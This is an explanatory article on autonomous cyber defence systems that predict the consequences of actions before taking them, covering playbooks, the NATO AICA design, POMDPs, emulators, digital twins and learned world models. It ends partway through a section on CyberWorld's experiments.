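# Simulating the consequences of autonomous defensive actions before taking them

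## Why a defender would predict before it acts

An autonomous defender is a system that chooses and carries out actions to stop or limit harm without waiting for a person to approve each one. On a computer network, it may isolate a machine (cut it off from the others), block traffic, disable a user's account or restore a damaged file. In a car, it may brake. Research on networks has gone much further in detecting attacks than in responding to them. *Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the gap with HermeticWiper, a program that makes computers unusable, which Russia launched against Ukraine on the evening before the invasion of February 2022. Engineers analysed it within hours and supplied the signatures that identify it, but at least a month later it was still disabling Ukrainian computers.

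Software can respond quickly, but nearly every defensive action interrupts something, and a fast defender can interrupt the wrong thing before anybody notices. Chris Cardran, a security adviser at the software company Splunk, wanted a person to stay involved because a response could itself "cause some damage", according to MeriTalk's *DISA Official Urges Shift in Cyber Defense as AI Accelerates Threats*.

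Another remedy is to have the defender predict the likely consequences of each available action before it acts. To do this, it needs a model of its surroundings and time to run it. Whether prediction works better than a simple fixed rule depends on how good the model is and how much time the attacker leaves the defender.

### Playbooks and where they fail

The ordinary form of automated response involves no prediction at the moment of the alert. It follows a playbook, a procedure that somebody has written in advance: when an alert of this type arrives, take these steps. In its simplest form a playbook is just a function from alert types to actions. It has real virtues. It runs at once, an auditor can read it, and it does the same thing every time. (Lohn and colleagues found no autonomous cyber defence system in operational use in June 2023, so scripts of this kind evidently did not count.)

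Whoever writes a playbook has to predict what isolating a machine would do, but does so once, for a typical machine, perhaps a year before the alert.

Suppose a company's playbook isolates any machine on which an unfamiliar program starts reading files in bulk. If the machine is a laptop, one employee loses about an hour of work. But the company also has a file server that holds everyone's shared documents and collects security logs from the other machines. Isolating the server costs $20,000 in lost work. Theft of its data would cost $500,000, and an undisturbed intruder succeeds 80% of the time. These figures are invented.

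If an intruder is on the server, leaving the server connected costs 0.8 × $500,000 = $400,000 on average. Isolating it costs $20,000 if that stops the theft in time, so the playbook is clearly right. If the unfamiliar program is a new backup tool, isolation wastes $20,000, and twenty such false alarms cost as much as one undisturbed intruder does on average. The $20,000 is also too low, because it leaves out the effect on the logs. While the server is off the network, the company sees less of what is happening on its other machines, and the intruder may already have reached one of them. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* reported that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) recommends keeping central logs on a separate, tamper-protected platform, which the company in the example has not done.

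The same action can do far more harm in a different setting. Kott, Théron and colleagues (2019), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0*, consider a military vehicle in combat on which a system file has changed and an unknown radio transmission has appeared. Shutting down the radio is an obvious response, and it would do almost no harm in a garage. In their example, it may lead to a state in which the vehicle is still fighting and one of its weapon systems malfunctions. They do not say whether the shutdown or the malware causes the malfunction, and a defender would have to work out the same question.

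The natural fix is to add exceptions to the rules. Nitin Pillai, chief technology officer of the security vendor Appgate, described an automated "kill switch" that would quarantine AI agents whose behaviour departs from the normal. For mission-critical systems, organisations could keep a person in the decision so that false positives do not cause needless shutdowns, according to MeriTalk's *AI Agents Could Become Agencies' 'Most Dangerous Insider Threat,' Experts Warn*. Exceptions may be enough for a company with only one server that needs special treatment, but they can only refer to things their author thought to record. Isolating a file server causes little disruption on a Sunday night, much more on a Tuesday morning, and more still if the defender has already isolated the machine that holds the backups. There are soon too many such combinations to write a rule for each, and computing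 the consequences starts to look easier than listing them.

### The loop, step by step

A defender that predicts before acting goes through roughly the following steps, shown here for the alert on the file server.

1. **Observe.** The defender collects the evidence: the alert, recent logins, the volume of data leaving the network.
2. **Estimate the state.** The same evidence fits an intruder, a new backup tool, or an intruder who has already moved on to a second machine. The defender gives each possibility a probability.
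3. **Propose actions.** It could isolate the server, block only outgoing traffic, disable the account that runs the program, or do nothing for now.
4. **Simulate each action.** Starting from the possible states, the defender computes what would follow. One simulated course of events that begins with a candidate action is a rollout. Chance plays a part in what happens next, so each action usually needs many rollouts. They may run in an abstract program or in a digital twin, a replica of this particular network that engineers keep in step with it.
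5. **Cost the outcomes.** Lost work, stolen data and missing logs have to go into one unit before anyone can compare them.
6. **Act.** The simplest rule picks the action with the lowest average cost.
7. **Compare the result with the prediction.** Suppose that the model predicted an end to the bulk reading once the account was disabled, and the reading goes on. Then the estimate of the state was wrong, or the model was. Either way the defender has learned something, and it returns to the second step.

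A playbook skips from the first step to the sixth. Its users may check afterwards whether the action worked, but without a recorded prediction they have less to compare the result with.

### The NATO design of 2019

Kott and colleagues described this loop early and in detail. They belonged to a NATO research task group that worked from 2016 to 2019 on software agents for defending military equipment. The group based its design on a single vehicle, vessel or drone whose computers malware has entered or may have entered. The enemy jams its communications, and nobody on board has the skill or time for cyber defence, so the agent has to decide alone. The group accepted that an action might "break" a friendly computer or delete important data, and required the agent to have some way to weigh risks and benefits before it did anything destructive.

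In the AICA design, a sensing component gathers data and a second component uses the data to estimate the current state. The agent also keeps three stores of knowledge. The first, which the group calls the "world model", describes what the vehicle, its surroundings and the threats look like in normal and degraded conditions. The second holds the current state and its history. The third, "world dynamics", holds patterns of how one state leads to another, each with an estimate of how far to trust it. In most of the later literature, a "world model" is something that predicts, so AICA's counterpart is the world dynamics together with the descriptions they draw on.

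Planning then uses two functions. The first, f_a, takes a state and returns the feasible actions. For the vehicle in combat, these might be doing nothing, shutting down the radio, or shutting down the entire computer system. The second, f_w, takes a state and an action and returns a set of possible future states, with probabilities where they are available. Applying the two functions in turn produces a tree of actions and consequences, and a path through the tree is a plan. The group stressed that f_w has to cover both the action's effects and any changes that would have happened anyway.

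A separate component chooses a plan by scoring the predicted states against the mission's goals, such as keeping the crew safe or information intact, and weighing effectiveness, speed and risk. In urgent situations it takes one of the first plans available, so the comparison is least thorough in combat, when a wrong action may do the most harm.

The agent needs to carry out only the first action of its chosen plan before observing its surroundings again. If an action might lead to any of three states, the agent can see which one resulted and plan from there. Kott and colleagues also considered letting the agent carry out a whole plan without consulting the planner, but noted that this gives up the chance to refine the plan. The component that carries out the actions has an effects monitoring function, which detects changes in the surroundings and requests an adjustment when they are unsatisfactory.

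The whole design is a blueprint, presented as an initial assumption and not tested in a complete agent. The proposal acknowledges that the planning tree may grow exponentially and would probably need pruning. It leaves the revision of a plan during execution for later study and lists the use of the confidence estimates as an open problem. These are large omissions because they affect how long the planner takes and what it does when a prediction is wrong. The design does establish the division of labour, and later systems differ mostly in which of its parts they build.

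### World model, belief and POMDP

In standard notation, sₜ is the true state of the system at step t, aₜ is the defender's action, and oₜ is what the defender observes. The history up to step t is hₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ).

A **world model** is anything that predicts the next state or observation from the history and a proposed action. Engineers may write it by hand, or an algorithm may learn it from data. A model that works on states gives P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), the probability of each next state given the present state and the action. One that works on observations gives P(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ), the probability of each next observation given the history and the action. In the invented figures, one entry of such a model is the 0.8 probability of a successful theft when an intruder is on the server and the defender takes no action.

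A **belief** is the defender's set of probabilities over the states the system may be in:

bₜ(s) = P(sₜ = s | hₜ)

Suppose the defender assigns a probability of 0.3 to an intruder on the file server and 0.7 to a harmless backup tool. Leaving the server alone then costs 0.3 × $400,000 = $120,000 on average, while isolating it costs $20,000. If the defender assigns the intruder a probability of only 0.01, with the same alert and costs, leaving the server alone costs $4,000 on average and isolation is the worse choice.

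A **partially observable Markov decision process**, or POMDP, puts these pieces into one model of repeated choice. It consists of:

- a set of states S, a set of actions A and a set of observations Ω;
- a transition function T(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- an observation function Z(o | s′, a), the probability of observing o after action a has led to s′;
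- a cost C(s, a) for taking action a in state s (many texts use a reward instead, which is the same thing with the sign reversed);
- a starting belief b₀, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later costs count for less.

T and Z together form a world model. A policy π is a rule that maps beliefs to actions, and solving the POMDP means finding the policy with the lowest expected total cost:

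minimise E[ Σₜ γᵗ C(sₜ, π(bₜ)) ]

"Partially observable" means that the defender sees o and has to infer s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. This second condition is awkward to meet, because an intruder's next move may depend on a password he copied three weeks ago, and the state then has to include that password. The number of states grows fast. Twenty machines, each either clean or compromised, already give 2²⁰ combinations, a little over a million, without counting passwords. Exact solutions are therefore out of reach for most networks, so practical systems approximate.

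### Planning at decision time and training in imagination

A defender can use a world model after an alert or before one. In planning at decision time, the defender simulates possible actions after the alert to choose which one to take. The AICA design works this way. In training in imagination, an algorithm trains a policy beforehand on many episodes simulated with the world model, adjusting the policy according to how they turn out. When a real alert comes, the trained policy returns an action without simulating the alternatives.

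*FOE-Dreamer* (2026) is a clear example of training in imagination. Its training repeats four phases. First, the current policy plays one episode in each of several parallel copies of a test network, while the system records observations, actions, rewards and the attacker's moves. Second, the system fits its world model and a separate predictor of the attacker to these recordings. Third, it runs the world model forward a fixed number of steps from recorded situations, with the policy choosing the defender's actions. Fourth, it improves the policy on these imagined rollouts, using a second network that estimates how good each situation is. The last phase takes no steps in the real test network, which keeps training within a three-day limit.

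*CyberWorld* (2026) also trains its policy in imagination. Its survey of earlier work uses the label "model-based" both for systems that track beliefs with hand-specified POMDPs and for a 2026 system by Li and colleagues that searches a tree of possible futures inside a learned model. A paper with "model-based" or "world model" in its title may therefore describe a defender that doesn't compare consequences when an alert arrives, since many such systems compare them only during training.

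A planner also adapts to new costs more easily than a trained policy. Suppose the company learns at noon that the file server must stay up until five because a contract depends on it. A planner needs only a new cost figure, which it can use for the next alert. A trained policy reflects the costs used in its training, so it needs retraining unless its designers made cost an input. A policy that returns only an action also leaves no prediction to compare with the result in the seventh step of the loop. Engineers can supply one by building the system to run the world model alongside the policy.

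In these respects, a policy trained in imagination is more like a playbook than the word "imagination" suggests. Its predictions were made earlier, for situations anticipated at the time. The policy is far more detailed than a written playbook and may respond well to combinations of evidence that no human author would have included, but that needs to be tested on a real network.

### The policy commitment of March 2026

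Governments have begun to commit to defenders of this general kind. The White House's *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026), released on 6 March, promises to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" (systems that plan and carry out tasks with little human direction) to "securely scale network defense and disruption". Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* treats this as a sign that US policy has moved from using AI as a security tool to using autonomous agents for defence and attack, though that may be reading a lot into one sentence. The strategy gives no method for choosing an agent's actions, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) noted five days later that the promised action plan did not appear to have come out with the strategy.

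Defenders are still under pressure to automate. In its alert of 30 November 2026, CISA reported numerous incidents in which attackers had used agentic tools against American government bodies and critical infrastructure. The security company Elastic found that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the first infection. John Harmon, one of its vice presidents, cited that figure in arguing for automated defence. Elastic sells security software, so it has an interest in making this argument, but a team that needs an hour to read an alert would respond too late if attackers moved at anything like that speed.

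In October 2026 the US Army was still giving its AI agents autonomy gradually. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, said that a person still checked all of its agents' work and that his staff were deciding task by task what to let an agent do alone (MeriTalk, *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks*, 2026). At the same conference Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, described Project Griffin, a programme to develop agents that detect malicious activity on Army networks and respond to it autonomously. The Army had received more than 100 proposals from industry and expected to name the first two winners that week.

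## Simulators and digital twins of the defended network

To compare actions, a defender needs the transition and observation functions, T and Z, for the network it protects. Engineers can write them by hand, measure them on a copy of the network, or combine the two methods.

### What a hand-built model contains

CAGE-2, a small simulated company network, is a standard benchmark for automated defence. Hammar (2024) describes each of its machines in *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems*. The network has four client computers, three enterprise servers and four operational machines, plus one machine each for the defender and the attacker. For every machine, the model includes the running programs, the ports on which they accept connections, the accounts they run under and their known flaws. One client, for example, accepts connections on port 3389, the usual port for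 remote desktops, through a program with a flaw publicly catalogued as CVE-2019-0708. The links between machines determine where an attacker can go next. A separate graph shows which services depend on which others, which a defender needs to know to work out which other services will be affected when a server goes down.

The model also needs a list of the moves each side can make. In CAGE-2, the attacker can scan for machines and open ports, exploit a flaw, guess passwords, gain administrator rights and stop services. The defender can analyse a machine, start decoy services, try to remove the attacker's program from a machine or restore it to an earlier saved state.

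Each move needs a probability of success and an effect on the state. Suppose an attacker controls a laptop and tries at every step to break into the file server, with an invented success probability of 0.3 per attempt. The probability that he succeeds within three steps is 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66. Isolating the laptop removes the link, so the probability drops to zero, but the laptop's user also loses network access. Restoring the laptop cleans it but leaves open the flaw the attacker used to get in. If the modeller forgets that the flaw remains, restoration will look like a permanent fix and the defender will choose it too often.

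Z needs the same treatment. A port scan raises an alert with some probability, and so does an employee who mistypes a password five times. In Hammar's formulation, ordinary users enter the model only through the alerts they cause.

Somebody also has to write the attacker. A simulator of this kind computes

sₜ₊₁ ~ f(sₜ, aₜᴰ, aₜᴬ)

The next state is a random draw from f, which works like T but takes the attacker's action aᴬ as well as the defender's action aᴰ. CAGE-2 comes with scripted attackers, including one that heads straight for the operational machines and another that takes over each zone of the network before moving to the next. When the script is fixed, the attacker's behaviour becomes part of T and the problem is an ordinary POMDP. Real attackers change their methods when they run into a defence, so Hammar treats four of his six case studies as games against an opponent who adapts.

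### Simulators and emulators

A simulator carries out an action such as "exploit the remote desktop flaw" by drawing a random number and, if the draw is favourable, changing a 0 to a 1. CybORG, the Australian defence department's program that runs CAGE-2, works this way. An emulator instead runs the actual software, so an attack involves a real login service, password guesses and log entries. The defender's response is a real firewall command, which can fail because of a misspelt interface name. Emulation can therefore reveal problems that nobody thought to model, such as a server that runs out of memory.

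An attack or a defensive reconfiguration can take several minutes in an emulator but milliseconds in a simulator (Hammar, 2026, *CSLE*). Training a policy typically takes thousands of actions. Ten thousand actions would take about three weeks at three minutes each, but ten seconds at one millisecond each.

The Cyber Security Learning Environment (CSLE), the open-source platform that Hammar developed for his thesis, contains both an emulator and a simulator. CyberWheel, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, also has both. Hammar compared CSLE with 18 other platforms and listed four as having both and ten, including CybORG, as simulators only. He was judging competitors to his own platform, and CSLE is the only one in his table with a tick in every column, so his entries are worth checking against each project's documentation.

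CSLE builds its copy of a network from containers, which package a program with the libraries and settings it needs. Each container acts as a host or a switch. Engineers set the speed and packet loss of the virtual links between them. By default, links between servers carry one gigabit per second without loss, while links to outside clients carry 100 megabits per second with 0.1% packet loss and occasional bursts of 1%. Scripts simulate users who arrive at random, use a service for a random length of time and move on to another with fixed probabilities. Other scripts carry out attacks from a list of scans, password guessing and exploits of known flaws. The defender can revoke certificates, block addresses, isolate or shut down servers, move them between zones and start decoys. Monitoring programs on each machine together report thousands of measurements per time step.

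### Estimating the model from the copy

Hammar's method uses the emulator to measure the numbers that people would otherwise have to guess when building a model by hand. Engineers build a copy of the network, run attacks and defensive actions in it at fixed intervals (such as every 30 seconds), and store the measurements. Each interval becomes one time step t of the POMDP.

The engineers launched the attacks themselves, so they can know the true state at every step, which the defender of a live network never does. In the simplest case, estimation is then just counting:

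Ẑ(o | s) = (intervals in state s with observation o) / (intervals in state s)

Suppose the copy of the network runs for 400 intervals with an intruder on the file server, and 300 of them have more than 50 alerts. The estimated probability of more than 50 alerts in an interval with an intruder is then 0.75. If the copy also runs for 2,000 intervals without an intruder, and 100 of them have more than 50 alerts, the estimate without an intruder is 0.05. More than 50 alerts is therefore fifteen times as likely with an intruder as without one, and the defender can use that ratio to update its belief that an intruder is present. These figures are invented, but collecting that much data at 30 seconds per interval would take 20 hours. Transition probabilities can be estimated by counting in the same way. When part of the state is hidden even in the copy, CSLE can use expectation-maximisation, which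 alternates between inferring the hidden states and re-estimating the probabilities until the estimates settle.

The probabilities of rare events are hard to estimate. If an exploit worked in two of ten tries, its estimated success probability is 0.2, but the true probability could easily be 0.05 or 0.5.

Once the model has been estimated, an algorithm uses the simulator to search for a good policy. The engineers then run the policy back in the emulator, where it receives live measurements and executes its actions. If it does badly, they collect more data, re-estimate the model and train again. In four of the six case studies in the thesis, all this happens before any alert, so the resulting policy acts without running simulations.

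The later CSLE paper gives the most direct test of how well policies carry over from simulator to emulator. Hammar trained policies for six problems, including when to block traffic, when to rebuild a compromised server and how many copies of a service to keep running. The policies did slightly worse in the emulator than in the simulator, but the learning curves stayed close. He attributes the difference to factors such as network delays and background processes that the model leaves out.

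The simulator's probabilities came from the same emulator that later tested the policies, so the small gap shows that a modest statistical model can summarise the emulator well. It does not show whether the emulator resembles a working company network, and Hammar did not run the policies in a production network, for safety and operational reasons.

The emulated traffic is especially open to doubt. The default link settings are based on network measurements published in 1997 and 2002, and a formula determines when users come and go. In the invented example, the 0.05 figure for a burst of alerts without an intruder would apply to these scripted users. In a real company, most people log in around nine on Monday, and someone occasionally installs a backup tool that reads the whole file server. Such events could make the false alarm rate several times higher, and a defender that relied on the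 0.05 figure would then isolate machines far too readily.

### Ranking machines in simulation, testing commands in emulation

The emulators described so far are used before an incident. *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (Gao, Li and Hammar, August 2026) uses one during recovery from an attack. Someone recovering a network has to decide which machine to repair next, and then exactly which commands to run. A simulator can help with the order of repair but not with the commands, because it represents "evict the attacker" as a single symbol, while doing this on a real machine takes a series of system commands.

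Planning starts with a 14-billion-parameter language model that the team fine-tuned on about 68,000 security incidents and the responses to them. The model identifies the attacker's probable techniques from the alerts. The system runs it ten times and keeps the techniques that appear in more than half of the outputs.

Next, the system builds an attack graph, a map of the network on which each arrow carries the probability that an attacker on one machine can break into another. It draws the arrows from the dependencies among the machines in the digital twin, and estimates the probabilities from the outcomes of repeatedly trying the suspected techniques on each connection in the twin. This is the estimation method from Hammar's thesis, applied to one incident after it has begun.

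The simulator then runs different repair orders on the graph while the attack keeps spreading. In the paper's example, the machine to repair first is one that connects two compromised regions of the network, because repairing it makes further spread less likely.

Once the system has picked a machine to repair, it switches to emulation. Repair has six stages: contain the attack, assess it, preserve the evidence, evict the attacker, harden the machine and restore its services. The language model proposes actions for the next stage and the twin executes them. An action's penalty is the time it takes in the twin, or infinity if it fails there.

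The team tested the design on a network of five servers behind a gateway, with attacks that compromised three, four or all five servers. It fully recovered the network in about 90% of cases, averaged over 50 runs. General-purpose language models did so in less than 75% of cases, and two earlier systems built on language models in 50 to 65%. Every system received the same order of repair, so the differences come from the choice of commands. One of the earlier systems also looks ahead with a language model but doesn't test its commands in a twin. Its low score suggests that such testing accounts for a good part of the improvement, though the systems also differ in other respects.

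### Rehearsing every command

The successor, *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (Gao, Chen and Li, 2026), appeared in the same month. It uses a larger network and tests commands more strictly. It also uses the twin to replay the attack that the language model has inferred. Any differences between the replay and the real evidence are returned to the model, which revises its account once.

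Their simulator for ranking the machines is simpler than the earlier one. A safe machine stays safe while the defender repairs another, so the attack no longer spreads. Every compromised machine also counts the same while it waits, so a file server that the whole company needs is treated as no more urgent than a spare laptop. Under these assumptions, the best order is roughly to do the quickest repairs first. This makes the calculation easy, but it ignores the risk of the attack spreading from a particular machine, which is why one machine got priority in the earlier paper's illustration.

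The system handles commands much more carefully. For the first machine on the list, a language model proposes two candidate actions and writes two rollouts for each, up to the end of the repair. A second language model turns every action into recovery commands and verification commands, which check whether the recovery commands worked. The system then puts each candidate through the following procedure.

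1. It checks that the commands are compatible with the network, meaning with the containers, files, services, interfaces and network paths that are available. An instruction to restart a service that the machine does not have should fail here, before it has run anywhere.
2. It restores the twin to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the network's state just before the decision.
3. It executes the commands in the twin and uses the verification commands to see whether the intended change has happened. Later actions in a rollout start from the state that the earlier ones left behind.
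4. It records the time taken as the cost, or an infinite cost if either test fails.

In symbols, the cost of an action a is

c(a) = time to execute a's commands in the twin, if a passes both tests; ∞ otherwise

and the cost of a candidate is the total over a rollout, averaged over its rollouts. The system chooses the cheaper candidate, restores the checkpoint once more and executes the commands for that action. It feeds the result back to the language model and repeats the whole procedure for the next action. If both candidates have infinite cost, it does nothing, and the attempt counts as a failure.

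Restoring the checkpoint keeps the comparison fair. Otherwise, the first candidate might kill the attacker's program, and the second would start on a partly repaired machine and look quicker than it is. A live network can't be reset this way, which is the main reason for having a twin.

An average that includes an infinite cost is itself infinite, so one failed command anywhere in either rollout rules out the candidate, even if its first action was good. If one rollout in ten contains a failed command, a candidate with two rollouts survives with probability 0.9², or 0.81. With ten rollouts, it would survive with probability 0.35. More rollouts normally improve a planner's estimate, but here they would also make the planner discard more good actions. Gao and colleagues used only two, which keeps the problem small.

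The testbed has about 33 components on several subnets, adapted from CSLE. Some machines belong to more than one subnet, so an attacker can use them as stepping stones. There are three attack scenarios:

- The novice guesses passwords on three kinds of login service, exploits Shellshock (a flaw in a common Linux command interpreter) and uses a further flaw to gain administrator rights.
- The experienced attacker combines SambaCry, a flaw in file-sharing software, with password guessing, the same route to administrator rights, an attack on a web application's database and a flaw in a search server.
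- The expert uses no password guessing. He enters through a file-sharing server at the edge of the network, attacks the web application and the search server, and finishes by exploiting SambaCry again on a file-sharing server deep inside.

The table gives the share of trials that ended in full recovery.

| Scenario | Gao and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
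| Novice | 90% | 72% | 68% | 71% |
| Experienced | 88% | 66% | 62% | 67% |
| Expert | 86% | 59% | 55% | 60% |

The new system leads the best general-purpose model in each row (72, 67 and 60%) by 18, 21 and 26 percentage points. The paper's headline range of 18 to 31 points includes the comparison with the weakest model on the hardest attack. The lead grows with the difficulty of the attack because the general-purpose models get worse much faster. They also used seven to fifteen actions per machine, while the new system typically used six, one for each stage. However, the new system's planning takes well over an hour per incident.

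The paper does not report how many trials each percentage is based on. If each were based on 100, an 18-point lead would be more than three standard errors and unlikely to be due to chance.

### What the success rates measure

A trial counts as a success if the repair reaches the last of the six stages and the commands pass validation in the twin. However, the planner has already run its candidate commands in that twin, from the same checkpoint, and discarded those that failed, so its final choice has passed the test once before being scored. The paper does not make clear whether the general-purpose models could also try several candidates first. If they could not, part of the planner's lead comes from testing its commands in advance.

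When the new system failed, it was most likely because it found no candidate that passed, in which case it took no action. On a live network, commands could also pass in the twin and then break something in the original. A twin is supposed to prevent such failures, but this experiment was very unlikely to produce one because the final commands also ran in the twin rather than on an original network. The 90% figure is best read as how often the planner finds commands that work in the environment where it tests them. It is unknown how many of those commands would work on a live network.

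The choice of attacks also limits the result. The flaws in the three scenarios that have catalogue numbers date from 2010 to 2017. The language models' training data very probably included many descriptions of how to repair them, so a newly discovered flaw would be a harder test.

The experiments still give a good reason not to let a language model run commands directly on a live network. Even the best general-purpose models failed in 28 to 40% of trials, although the attacks were old and well documented. Rehearsing actions in an imperfect twin is worthwhile if it catches a large share of those failures and nobody treats a pass as proof of safety.

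Researchers could run a better test without a real company by emulating two identical networks and treating one as the original. They would change the original as real networks change, for example by applying a few patches, moving a service and adding some accounts. The planner would rehearse in the unchanged copy and then execute its chosen commands in the changed original. The drop in the success rate would measure how much the method depends on an exact copy.

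### How a twin falls out of step

A digital twin matches the network at best on the day it is built. Afterwards, administrators install patches, employees change passwords, and someone forgets to close a port opened for a supplier. An attack also changes the network, as does every defensive action.

In the file server example, the company's engineers build a twin on Friday, and on Monday an administrator moves the nightly backups onto that server. When an alert arrives on Tuesday, the defender tests isolating the server in the twin. Every check passes and the disruption looks modest, but isolating the server in the live network stops the backups. A compatibility check cannot catch this if it compares the commands with the files and services in the twin, where the backups still run somewhere else.

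Hammar puts this problem first among his suggestions for future research. Using his method continuously would mean updating the twin as the infrastructure changes, and he had made only a preliminary study of how to do that. His CSLE paper proposes repeating the loop after configuration changes and software updates. That is sound in principle, but each round means rebuilding the copy, collecting new data, re-estimating the model and retraining the policy. With the invented figures above, collecting the data alone would take 20 hours, or less with several copies running in parallel, and a busy network could change again in that time.

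One result from the thesis suggests how much a stale model can hurt a defender's performance. Hammar took the strongest policy from the CAGE-2 leaderboard, which had trained on one fixed network layout. Against the attacker that heads straight for the operational machines, it scored about −14 over 100 steps, where a score closer to zero is better. When he shuffled the layout of the user and enterprise zones at the start of each episode but kept the programs, flaws and attacker's script the same, the score fell to −429. That average comes from only three random seeds and varied widely, but a thirtyfold difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

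Cloud systems have a quicker remedy. In the earlier of the two papers, Gao and colleagues suggest taking snapshots of the affected components after an incident and running them in a private cloud. Such a twin would be as recent as the snapshot and would include whatever the attacker had changed.

Snapshots are less useful when the network contains physical equipment. In *An Emulation-Anchored Digital Twin Testbed for Cyberattack and Defense Analysis*, Rawat, Bairagi and colleagues (2026) built an emulated hospital with patient records, segmented networks and the kind of industrial controllers that run ventilation. They call it "emulation-anchored" to avoid implying live, two-way synchronisation with a real hospital, and they left the connection to physical devices for later. A container can imitate a controller's protocol convincingly, but it will not reproduce the quirks of a particular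 manufacturer's hardware.

Strictly speaking, then, the hospital testbed and the networks in the two August papers are emulators, not digital twins. They could become twins if somebody connected each one to a real network that it copies.

Drift can also be mistaken for an error in the account of an attack. In the design by Gao, Chen and Li, the language model revises its account when the replayed attack differs from the real evidence. An outdated twin would produce the same sort of difference. The model might then replace a correct account with a wrong one that happens to fit the old network, and the planner would repair the wrong machines. Engineers could guard against this by regularly comparing the twin with the real network during quiet periods, when no attack could explain a mismatch.

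## World models learned from data

In Hammar's method, engineers decide what counts as a state and estimate the probabilities from measurements. With a latent world model, an algorithm does both, using recordings of the network. It learns its own summary of the situation, a list of numbers whose meanings nobody specifies, and how that summary changes after each action. The summary is called "latent", or hidden, because it doesn't appear in the recordings.

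The technique comes from Dreamer, a family of algorithms that Danijar Hafner and colleagues developed for tasks such as video games and robot control. *CyberWorld*, published in September 2026, adapts the third version of Dreamer to network defence.

### Training the model

The defender in *CyberWorld* works in the CyberWheel simulator and receives five bits for each machine at every step: whether the machine is present, is a decoy, is isolated, is the source of a current alert, and has ever been the source of an alert. A file server that sets off its first alert would have the row (1, 0, 0, 1, 1). The bits leave out the target of the suspicious activity because including it would reveal the attacker's next move.

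The model processes each step of a recorded episode as follows.

1. A neural network, the encoder, turns all the rows into one fixed-length list of numbers, eₜ. In the graph version, each machine's row first picks up information from neighbouring machines, so an alert on a laptop affects how the encoder represents the server next to it.
2. The model updates its running memory of the episode, mₜ, from the previous memory, the previous latent state and the defender's last action: mₜ = f(mₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁).
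3. The model predicts the new latent state zₜ from memory alone, as a probability distribution p(zₜ | mₜ). It then computes a second distribution, q(zₜ | mₜ, eₜ), which also uses the new observation. Training pushes the two together, so the model learns to anticipate observations before they arrive.
4. Further networks use mₜ and zₜ to reconstruct the machines' bits and the reward, and to predict whether the episode continues. If they do badly, the latent state has lost something important, and training adjusts all the networks to recover it.

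In CyberWorld, mₜ consists of 1,024 numbers and zₜ of 32 variables with 32 possible values each. Together they summarise the history and so take the place of a POMDP's belief, but training does not guarantee that they match the true probabilities.

The policy trains entirely on imagined sequences that start from recorded situations, as in *FOE-Dreamer*. Each sequence runs for 15 steps. The model draws every new latent state from p, because no observation is available to correct it, and the reward network predicts the reward. A critic network estimates how much reward would follow after the last step. The algorithm makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than the critic estimated.

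Training begins with 50 episodes of random actions. After that, the system alternates between one new episode in the simulator and 32 rounds of updates to the model and the policy. An episode on the smallest network has 50 steps, and between episodes the policy can train on as many as 120,000 imagined steps. This is why the method needs so little experience of the network, though it requires more computation.

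### Making rare events count

Most of the bits stay the same from one step to the next. If two of the 80 bits a model has to reconstruct have just changed, a model that copies the previous step gets 78 right and misses the intrusion. *CyberWorld* therefore gives a changed bit five times the normal weight in the training error. In this hypothetical example, the two changed bits then make up 10 of 88 units of weight (11%) instead of 2 of 80 (2.5%).

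Large rewards and penalties are also rare. They arise mainly when a decoy catches the attacker or when the defender exceeds its decoy limit. Steps with a reward or penalty of at least 50 get half the total weight in the reward error, and all other steps share the other half. If a batch of 256 has five such steps, each counts about 50 times as much as an ordinary step. The simulator never blocks an action, so the policy can learn in imagination to respect the decoy limit only if the model predicts the penalty for exceeding it.

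This weighting gives catches such a large share of the training weight that the model will tend to overestimate the chance that a decoy has caught the attacker when the evidence is unclear. This probably does little harm with decoys, but a defender that overestimated the chance of a theft in the same way would isolate servers too readily.

### Network mechanisms and attacker behaviour

A learned model has to predict the attacker as well as the network, and the attacker may change at any time. *CyberWorld* separates the two mathematically:

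T_c(s′ | s, aᴰ) = Σ T_mech(s′ | s, aᴰ, aᴬ) · π_c(aᴬ | bᴬ), summed over the attacker's possible moves aᴬ

T_mech describes the network's mechanisms, such as which exploits work on which services and how a decoy responds to a connection. π_c is the probability that an attacker with strategy c and belief bᴬ about the network makes a given move.

Suppose a break-in attempt on the file server succeeds with probability 0.3. One attacker makes the attempt at 80% of steps, while another prefers laptops and makes it at 10%. The probability that the server is compromised at each step is 0.24 against the first attacker and 0.03 against the second. The 0.3 is part of T_mech and is the same for both attackers, who differ only in π_c.

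A model that had already learned T_mech would therefore have much less left to learn when a new attacker appeared. A model-free policy, which maps observations directly to actions, has no separate model of the network to reuse. An appendix supports the argument with an error bound that splits into a mechanism part and an attacker part.

The experiments do not test this promise. CyberWorld's model takes the defender's action as an input but not the attacker's, so it learns the blend, T_c, rather than T_mech and π_c separately. Every run also started from scratch against a single attacker. The team could have trained a model against one of the seven scripted attackers and counted the steps it needed to adapt to another.

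Even a cleanly separated model would have gaps. Recordings show only the mechanisms that past attackers have used, so a model trained on password guessers has no data on what happens when an attacker exploits the search server. The mechanisms also change, though more slowly than attackers do, and a patch that closes a flaw can alter T_mech abruptly.

### Steps needed to beat a fixed rule

The team trained CyberWorld on simulated networks of 15, 25, 50 and 100 machines, normally with three random seeds for each attacker. Four of the seven attackers gave usable results. Two try to take servers down and two try to steal data, and one of each pair works outward along the network's connections ("breadth-first"). The baseline rule scored zero against the other three, so the team did not count crossings for them.

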